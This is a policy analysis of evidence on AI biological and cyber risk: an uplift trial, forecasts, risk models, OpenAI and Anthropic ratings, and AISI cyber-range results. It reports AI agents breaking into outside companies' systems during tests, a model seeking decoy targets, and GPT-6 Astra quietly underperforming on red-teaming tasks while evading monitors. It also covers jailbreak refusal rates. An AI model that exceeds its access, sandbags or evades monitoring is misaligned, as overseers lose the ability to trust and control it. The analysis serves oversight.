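Hong and colleagues tested whether a model's knowledge translates into a person's ability. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The participants spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI.

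The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they produced was harmless. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered completion of three core tasks as their main measure of success. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be statistically significant.

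AI seemed more useful for getting started than for finishing. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group did better on 21 of them. 69% of the AI group succeeded in keeping human cells alive, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The models were less helpful for analysing genetic sequences, where they often gave wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

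Since so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. This analysis was post hoc, so it is weaker evidence than the measure the researchers had registered. Their estimate for completing all three core tasks is 1.3, and it would be wrong to multiply 1.4 by itself for each task, which would give almost 3.

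### What a 5% completion rate can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so one or two more successes in either group would have changed the comparison noticeably. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI and AI doubles their odds of success, about 12% would succeed with it, or nine or ten people out of 77. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

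The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a standard formula suggests they would have needed more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial is therefore not good evidence that AI has no effect.

The results are good evidence against a very large effect, at least for these models and tasks. The median forecast beforehand was that 27% of novices could complete the core tasks with AI. If that were true, a group of 77 would have four or fewer successes only about once in a million trials. Even an increase of ten percentage points is hard to reconcile with the data, because a 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly minus 10 to plus 7 points.

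A much smaller increase could still matter, because an attack needs only one capable person. Suppose 10,000 people want to make a weapon, and AI raises the share who could do it from 1% to 2%. Then 100 more people could make one. In a trial with 77 people in each group, the same change would mean about one success without AI and one or two with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

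Nine people with very little laboratory experience completed the core tasks in eight weeks, and an attacker might spend years on them, so the low completion rate does not prove that novices can't do this work. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one process. An attacker would not have these advantages and would also have to avoid being noticed.

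The trial also can't show what later models can do. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. Two organisations, one of them the industry's Frontier Model Forum, funded the trial and each had a representative on its advisory board, but they had no authority over its design.

### Forecasting an epidemic

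No trial can measure how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die, so analysts have to rely on judgement. In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people.

The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules) and the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

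Multiplying each chance by 100,000 deaths gives the expected number of deaths a year.

| Situation | Chance of an epidemic in a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' baseline | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches the top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 400 |

These figures are minimums, because the survey counted only epidemics that killed at least 100,000 people. If such an epidemic killed 2.5 million people on average, every figure in the last column would be 25 times as high, with a baseline of 7,500 deaths a year and a highest figure of 37,500. The assumption about severity would change the result more than the assumption about AI does.

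The survey doesn't estimate the likelihood of attacks below its threshold, which is 2,000 times the 50 deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe in California, New York and Illinois. It therefore gives no estimate for an attack that killed 500 people, though such an attack would easily meet the legal definition of harm.

Oddly, the experts gave a higher risk for a test score than for AI that enables half of non-experts to make a live virus, even though making a virus is much closer to an attack. They may have taken the test score as a sign of wider abilities, or the difference may be noise in a small survey.

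o3 had already met the condition for the 1.5% estimate by the time the institute published the survey, so it is also unclear how to use that estimate. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later panel of 77 people whose median estimate was again 0.3%, even though the condition had been met. The panel's members and exact question were different, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. But they suggest that people who say what they would believe after a certain test result may not believe it once the result arrives.

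### How forecasters reacted to the trial

Parry and colleagues asked the panel to predict what share of novices would complete the core tasks in the trial. The panel included superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

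The virologists' estimates were furthest from the result, although they know the work best. A regulator who relied only on specialists might have overestimated how much these models help novices. However, the groups were small, and this was a single trial.

After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The panel's views, which had been very far apart, converged somewhat. In the first survey, a quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

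A regulator could not have used these answers to apply a risk threshold. The first section used a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. A quarter of the panel put the risk at half that limit or less, and another quarter put it at 100 times the limit or more. These estimates also include laboratory accidents and attacks without AI, so the regulator would have to work out how much of the risk comes from a particular model.

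The panel agreed that AI uplift matters. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of epidemic risk would rise to 0.7%. According to Parry and colleagues, a five-fold increase in success therefore goes with roughly twice the risk. The smaller rise in risk is plausible because AI would not help equally with every other obstacle between a novice and an epidemic.

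### Converting uplift into expected deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes the steps after uplift explicit. He is also one of the trial's senior authors. His model covers attacks by individuals or very small groups and multiplies six numbers:

- how many people have a given level of education
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
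- what share of those someone would catch or stop
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

He then considers AI that would enable another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that could also help plan an attack. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000.

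The top of that range is about 250 times the bottom. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave a lower central estimate of 8,000 deaths a year, with a similarly wide range. Averaging more opinions would not necessarily narrow the range, because nobody has good data on how many people would attempt such an attack.

Righetti's model is more useful for showing which facts matter. The trial's results are hard to reconcile with an increase as large as the ten percentage points he assumes, even though the trial's tasks were simpler than making influenza. His more alarming scenario therefore probably did not apply to the models of mid-2025. The trial would have to be run again to find out whether it applies to later models.

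Righetti's estimates also leave out governments, larger organisations, and weapons that do not spread from person to person, so a low figure for lone attackers would not show that a model is safe.

### OpenAI's precautionary "High" rating

OpenAI had to classify a model while the trial was still running. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can research a question, use a web browser and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as part of the same family as o3.

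ChatGPT Agent was the first product that OpenAI rated "High" for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). The rating means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model had reached this threshold, but it applied the rating and the required safeguards as a precaution. It gave the same reason for the rating when it released GPT-5.

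NTI's *Risky Business* praises this decision as a model for other developers, and the timing of the trial supports that view. Participants could use o3 from the start and GPT-5 in the final weeks, so the trial tested models much like the ones OpenAI was rating. But Hong and colleagues did not publish their results until February 2026, and OpenAI would have had to delay the launch of ChatGPT agent by seven months to wait for them.

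The results would not have settled the rating anyway, because OpenAI's threshold depends on "meaningful" help and does not quantify it. People could cite the trial for or against the rating, depending on whether they consider a 1.4-fold increase in success at each task meaningful or want to see more novices complete the whole sequence.

### Anthropic's thresholds for known and new weapons

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, one with catastrophic potential. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new weapon, so that a well-funded team would no longer have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

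In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it said it was hard to be fully confident. It would have done so "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". This works like the EU's presumption for models above the compute threshold, but Anthropic relies on earlier models and tests rather than training compute.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below the CB-2 threshold but near it. The best evidence that the model had crossed the threshold came from an exercise in protecting a crop against a disease. Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to write a plan. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Graders ranked two of the general microbiologists' plans above all three specialists' plans, and estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

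The exercise is suggestive but small. If all six teams were equally good, general teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Even equal performance would be worrying, since it would mean specialist knowledge no longer made a difference. But every team used the model, so the exercise does not show how much better the specialists would have done than the general teams without it.

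Other evidence suggested a lower risk. Experts who tested Mythos 5 found that it rarely produced truly new ideas and sometimes carried out plans despite noticing flaws in them. In a separate exercise, five teams used it to plan a catastrophic attack, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic could not check before the launch whether any of the model's biological designs would work.

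Anthropic puts Mythos 5 below CB-2, but thinks that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The two judgements are compatible because CB-2 is about replacing experts, not making them more effective. Suppose a team of experts has a 5% chance of developing a new weapon within a year, and a model raises it to 15%. The danger from this team has tripled, but the model does not meet the definition of CB-2 if the team still needs its leading specialist.

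A threshold based on replacing experts helps predict when new groups could enter the field, but it is of little use for assessing groups that already have experts. A company that added safeguards only when a model crossed the threshold would do nothing about those groups. Without waiting for a model to cross the threshold, Anthropic added filters for advanced biology to Fable 5, the version for general use, and limited the unfiltered abilities of Mythos 5 to vetted users. It judged the remaining catastrophic risk from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

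Anthropic reached the same pair of conclusions, CB-1 but not CB-2, for two later models, Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September, though it said it held this judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". The company can also change what it measures. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the changes since the previous report.

A cautious risk rating does not protect people if the safeguards are not running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in which the filters did not cover contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models. The models' rating did not change during that time, so a regulator who checked only the rating would have missed the problem.

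### Acting on a risk that nobody can rule out

The case for precaution is that leaving safeguards off a dangerous model could do far more harm than adding them to a harmless one. An epidemic could kill millions of people, and adding safeguards later would not undo the harm.

Precaution can make sense even if the company thinks the model is probably harmless. In the experts' forecasts, safeguards lowered the yearly chance of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%, which would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. If there were a 1 in 10 chance that AI had the dangerous ability, the safeguards would still prevent 85. Righetti values 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, so preventing 85 would be worth roughly $700 million a year. But this benefit depends on AI companies generally adopting safeguards and DNA suppliers checking their orders, so no single company could claim all of it.

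Unlike the reporting rules in Biden's executive order, a precautionary rating also gives companies a reason to test their models. If a model is rated dangerous until someone shows otherwise, a company that wants fewer restrictions has to produce evidence.

The objection is that the outcome then depends on missing evidence, some of which can never be collected. Nobody can run a trial in which volunteers carry out a real attack, and if a model does badly on a test, a sceptic can say that the testers asked the wrong questions. A company could therefore give every new model the same rating indefinitely, and the rating would no longer distinguish a model that triples a novice's chances of a successful attack from one that barely changes them.

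Blocking suspicious work also affects legitimate researchers. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had identified about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the company could not be certain whether the people involved meant harm or were doing ordinary science. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that Anthropic chose to block suspicious work rather than wait for certainty. If it blocked all 35 efforts and only one was meant for a weapon, it would have stopped 34 legitimate ones, some of which might have led to vaccines.

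The cases Anthropic described in detail all involved working scientists, some of whom had hidden the purpose of their research. The trial with novices has little bearing on such people. The company's own tests with experts are more relevant, but had only a handful of participants.

The objection is right about ratings that no evidence could change. But if a company treated a model as harmless until someone proved the danger, missing evidence would still decide the rating, only in the model's favour. It would be better for the company to state beforehand which result would lower the rating. For example, it could promise to relax its safeguards if a trial with more than 300 people in each group showed that AI increased success by no more than an agreed amount. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice could write such a condition into its systemic risk tiers.

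The trial would have to be repeated as new models are released, however. Hong and colleagues needed about eight months from the first session to publication, whereas Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only three months after Mythos 5. If a trial shows that a model helps novices, its more capable successors probably do so too, but a finding that a model does not help them may no longer hold for the model on sale when the result is published.

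## Cyberattack capability: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026, the UK government's AI testers reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish. Five months later, OpenAI gave its own model, GPT-6 Astra, its highest cyber rating, "Critical". The evidence behind these judgements is more direct than any evidence of biological risk, because a model can carry out the whole attack itself on computers built for the purpose. But regulators still can't determine from it how often real attacks would succeed or what they would cost.

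### What a cyber range measures

A cyber range is a test network that can be attacked without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has one called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours.

Older tests mostly used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. But each challenge tests only one skill, while in a cyber range the model has to combine many skills across several machines, as a real attacker would.

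A range is also much quicker to use than a laboratory trial. The trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, and its result depended on the volunteers as well as the models. AISI can rerun its range whenever a company gives it a new version of a model.

### Three completions in ten, then six

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports a second set of results. The table also covers "Cooling Tower", a range that imitates an industrial site.

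| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never finished, 16 of 32 steps on average | Never finished |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | Finished 3 of 10 attempts, 22 steps on average | Never finished |
| GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Never finished |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Finished 6 of 10 attempts | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, with a true success rate of 45%, the later one would still have at least three more successes than the earlier one about 13% of the time. The later version's success on the second range makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

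Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that the early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version. People who disagreed about how good the model was had sometimes looked at results for different versions. A regulator could make the same mistake and classify a model based on a weaker version than the one people are using.

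The score also depends on how many tokens the tester lets the model process. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. An attacker who allowed more tokens might get better results.

### What the simulation leaves out

Both ranges start with the attacker already inside the network. AISI adds that they have no active defenders, lack security tools that real networks often have, and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. It concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that it is uncertain whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

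These omissions could change the result a great deal. Suppose a model finishes 60% of the time when no one is trying to stop it. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping it at each of the 32 steps, it would finish about 12% of the time. With a 2% chance per step, it would finish about 31% of the time.

Failure also has no consequences in a simulation. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. In a real company, staff might respond to the first failed attempt by changing passwords and disconnecting machines, which would make later attempts harder.

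AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's separate set of narrower challenges on every attempt. This is another reason to make the tests harder, because those tasks can't measure how much better a later model is.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

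A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

- find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and develop working ways to exploit them at every level of severity, without human help
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), by Help Net Security, reported that this was a preliminary finding from internal tests. OpenAI nevertheless restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and paused internal work that did not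 meet the new security requirements.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two unknown flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found new flaws and combined them into working attacks.

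This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for its precautionary biological rating in 2025. Getting from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding took 25 days, because testers can check directly whether an attack on a browser works. They have no comparable way to check whether a model's plan for a weapon would work.

The definition still leaves room for judgement because it refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI did not specify how many. The expert tests that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. Finding flaws in two such difficult targets is a good reason to expect success against others.

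### What the rating restricted

OpenAI slowed some training before it confirmed the rating. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, gave two reasons for stronger safeguards during training: Astra's possible Critical rating and a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. After that incident, the company paused certain training for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, until 28 August.

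OpenAI released Astra despite the Critical rating because it judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI classified the model before judging how likely harm was, which is the same order as under the EU's rules.

One of those safeguards is training the model to refuse. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tries ten times has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts.

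Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI does not appear to have changed Astra's rating since. But in November it disclosed that the model had quietly underperformed on some internal tasks, including looking for weaknesses in AI systems, and that its monitors had mostly missed this (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*). This matters little for a model that already has the highest rating, but more for one just below a threshold, because its low score might not reflect what it can do.

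### Turning capability into expected damage

Neither a range result nor a Critical rating is an estimate of risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to bridge the gap by multiplying four numbers:

- how many groups carry out a certain kind of attack
- how many attempts each group makes in a year
- how likely an attempt is to succeed
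- how much damage a successful attack does

They built nine such models, for attacks ranging from simple email fraud to state espionage. For each, they first estimated the risk without useful AI, then how the four numbers would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve cyber tests of a given difficulty.

One of Murray and colleagues' models covers ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand money to release it. The criminals work in groups of about ten and attack medium-sized firms through known flaws in internet-connected software. Murray and colleagues estimate that there are 10 such groups, each making 200 attempts a year. They assume that about 10% of attempts succeed technically and about 30% of those lead to a ransom payment, typically around $100,000.

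Under these assumptions, there are 2,000 attempts a year, of which 200 succeed and 60 lead to ransom payments, worth $6 million in total. Victims also lose business and have to repair their systems. If the total loss, including any ransom, averages $500,000 per successful attack, the expected damage is $100 million a year.

The 10% figure is rough. Nine technical steps of the attack can fail, and Murray and colleagues' best guesses for each step's chance of success range from 50% to 90%. Multiplying these guesses gives an overall chance of about 6%. If AI made every step one-tenth more likely to succeed, the overall chance would be 2.4 times as high, so small improvements in a model could matter if they help throughout an attack.

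### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The ranges for groups and attempts come from Murray and colleagues, while those for success and loss are assumptions for this example.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 | $10 million to $400 million |
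| Attempts per group | 75 | 200 | 500 | $38 million to $250 million |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | 20% | $50 million to $200 million |
| Loss per success | $100,000 | $500,000 | $2.5 million | $20 million to $500 million |

The number of groups contributes most to the uncertainty, because its high value is 40 times its low one. Murray and colleagues estimated this number by multiplying an assumed 700 partners of large ransomware gangs by rough shares, such as the share that work in teams and the share that attack firms of this size. Testing an AI model would not improve these estimates.

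If each range covers 90% of the possibilities and the four inputs vary independently on a logarithmic scale, the expected damage could plausibly lie between $4 million and $900 million a year. That range is nearly as wide as Righetti's for biological attacks, even though ransomware attacks are common and the epidemic he describes has never happened.

The ranking would change if a successful attack could cost anything from $50,000 to $5 million, because loss would then matter more than the number of groups. In their own analysis, Murray and colleagues found that all four inputs contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

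A cyber range mainly helps estimate an attack's chance of success, and its result is hard to use even for that. Multiplying the later Mythos Preview's 60% completion rate by Murray and colleagues' 60% estimate for getting into the network would give a 36% success rate and expected damage of $360 million a year. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping each step, as assumed above, the success rate would be 7% and the expected damage $70 million a year, which is less than in the original example.

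Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They asked nine human experts about the ransomware risk model and used AI to imitate experts for the other eight risk models. Where they could compare the two groups, the humans expected much larger increases in risk than the imitated experts did, sometimes more than ten times larger. The paper's estimates of what AI could do also date from late 2025, before Mythos Preview.

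An average also doesn't show how the damage is distributed. Two hundred attacks that cost $500,000 each add up to $100 million, but each is far below the $1 billion in a single incident that California, New York and Illinois require for a catastrophe. A 1 in 20 yearly chance of a $2 billion attack on a power grid has the same expected damage, and that attack would exceed the threshold. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles such rare, very costly attacks poorly, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that damage exceeds a certain amount.

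### When defenders use the same model

An AI model that finds flaws for criminals can also find them for the companies that need to repair them. Murray and colleagues leave this defensive use out of their risk models, along with any safeguards that keep criminals from using the AI. They expect attackers to adopt new tools faster than defenders.

Defensive use would affect expected damage mainly by lowering attackers' chance of success. Suppose a capable model becomes available to everyone, the number of ransomware groups doubles to 20 because the work requires less skill, and their chance of success doubles to 20%. Expected damage then rises from $100 million to $400 million a year. To bring it back to $100 million, defenders would have to use the model to cut the attackers' chance of success from 20% to 5%.

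Whether they could do this depends partly on how quickly companies install patches. Murray and colleagues cite UK authorities' findings that criminals often have a working attack within a week of a patch's release, while 10% of devices may still lack the patch four months later. During that time, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw on devices that haven't been updated.

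This is a good argument for giving defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI planned to do with Astra's advanced functions. Makers of widely used software can repair flaws before criminals have a similar tool. But the medium-sized firms in the example would benefit only once they installed the repairs, and the head start would end when another company released an equally capable model without restrictions.

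A capability threshold can't reflect any of this. Astra would be just as good at finding flaws whether its release raised or lowered ransomware losses, so its rating would be the same.

### What the 2026 incidents made foreseeable

In 2026, AI agents being tested reached the systems of companies that had nothing to do with the tests. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) reports that the agents in the Hugging Face case ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. Astra was not involved.

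These incidents matter for classification because the definitions in California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act both refer to what is foreseeable. Developers now have a much weaker argument than they could have made before 2026 that an agent breaking into a stranger's computers during a test is speculation. The European Commission has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic about such cases.

The incidents are poor evidence of how likely such failures are, because their number means little without the number of tests. Five incidents in 10,000 tests would be a hundred times the rate of five in a million. The incidents also do not show how much damage a similar failure could do in a hospital or a power company.

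A cyber rating can leave out part of the danger. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, one level below Critical. The harm in the incident depended on the agents' skill, but also on what they tended to do and how well OpenAI had contained them. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

OpenAI later tested this tendency by giving models very hard tasks and placing decoy targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra, the more capable model, did not try in any. This is encouraging, but Astra could still make such attempts occasionally. If there were 100 tests, for example, zero attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. A model might also behave differently if it recognised the test.

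### Classifying a model without access to it

In May 2026, the European Commission had no access to Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the model, but that only the UK's AISI had been able to test it directly. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission's spokesperson would not say whether it had asked Anthropic for access.

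AISI, which had the best independent evidence, therefore had no role in classifying models under the AI Act, and the authority responsible for classification had to rely on what others published. It could have used AISI's results, but the first of them understated what the later version could do, and AISI had chosen its tests to track progress rather than to decide whether a model met the Act's definition.

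A regulator in this position can still use the compute presumption, which requires no access to the model. This is the best practical argument for keeping it, even though compute is a weak guide to cyber skill. The Commission would need much more information to designate a below-threshold model on the basis of its capabilities, or to check a provider's claim that its model is weaker than its training compute suggests.

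Counting users would not have helped identify the risk, because Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected technology and security companies. The restriction probably reduced the danger, but it also made any rule based on reach less likely to cover the model.

On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to demand information and evaluate models itself. Besides access, it would need staff who can design realistic tests and a secure place to run the model, since a regulator's copy or account gives attackers another target to steal. In May, it had not decided which EU body would receive access to OpenAI's model.

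Relying on voluntary access is a problem for the UK too. AISI could test Mythos Preview, but it could not test the later Mythos 5.1 before release. If a provider can decide each time whether outsiders may test its model, those outsiders may have good evidence about one version and none about the more capable version that replaces it.
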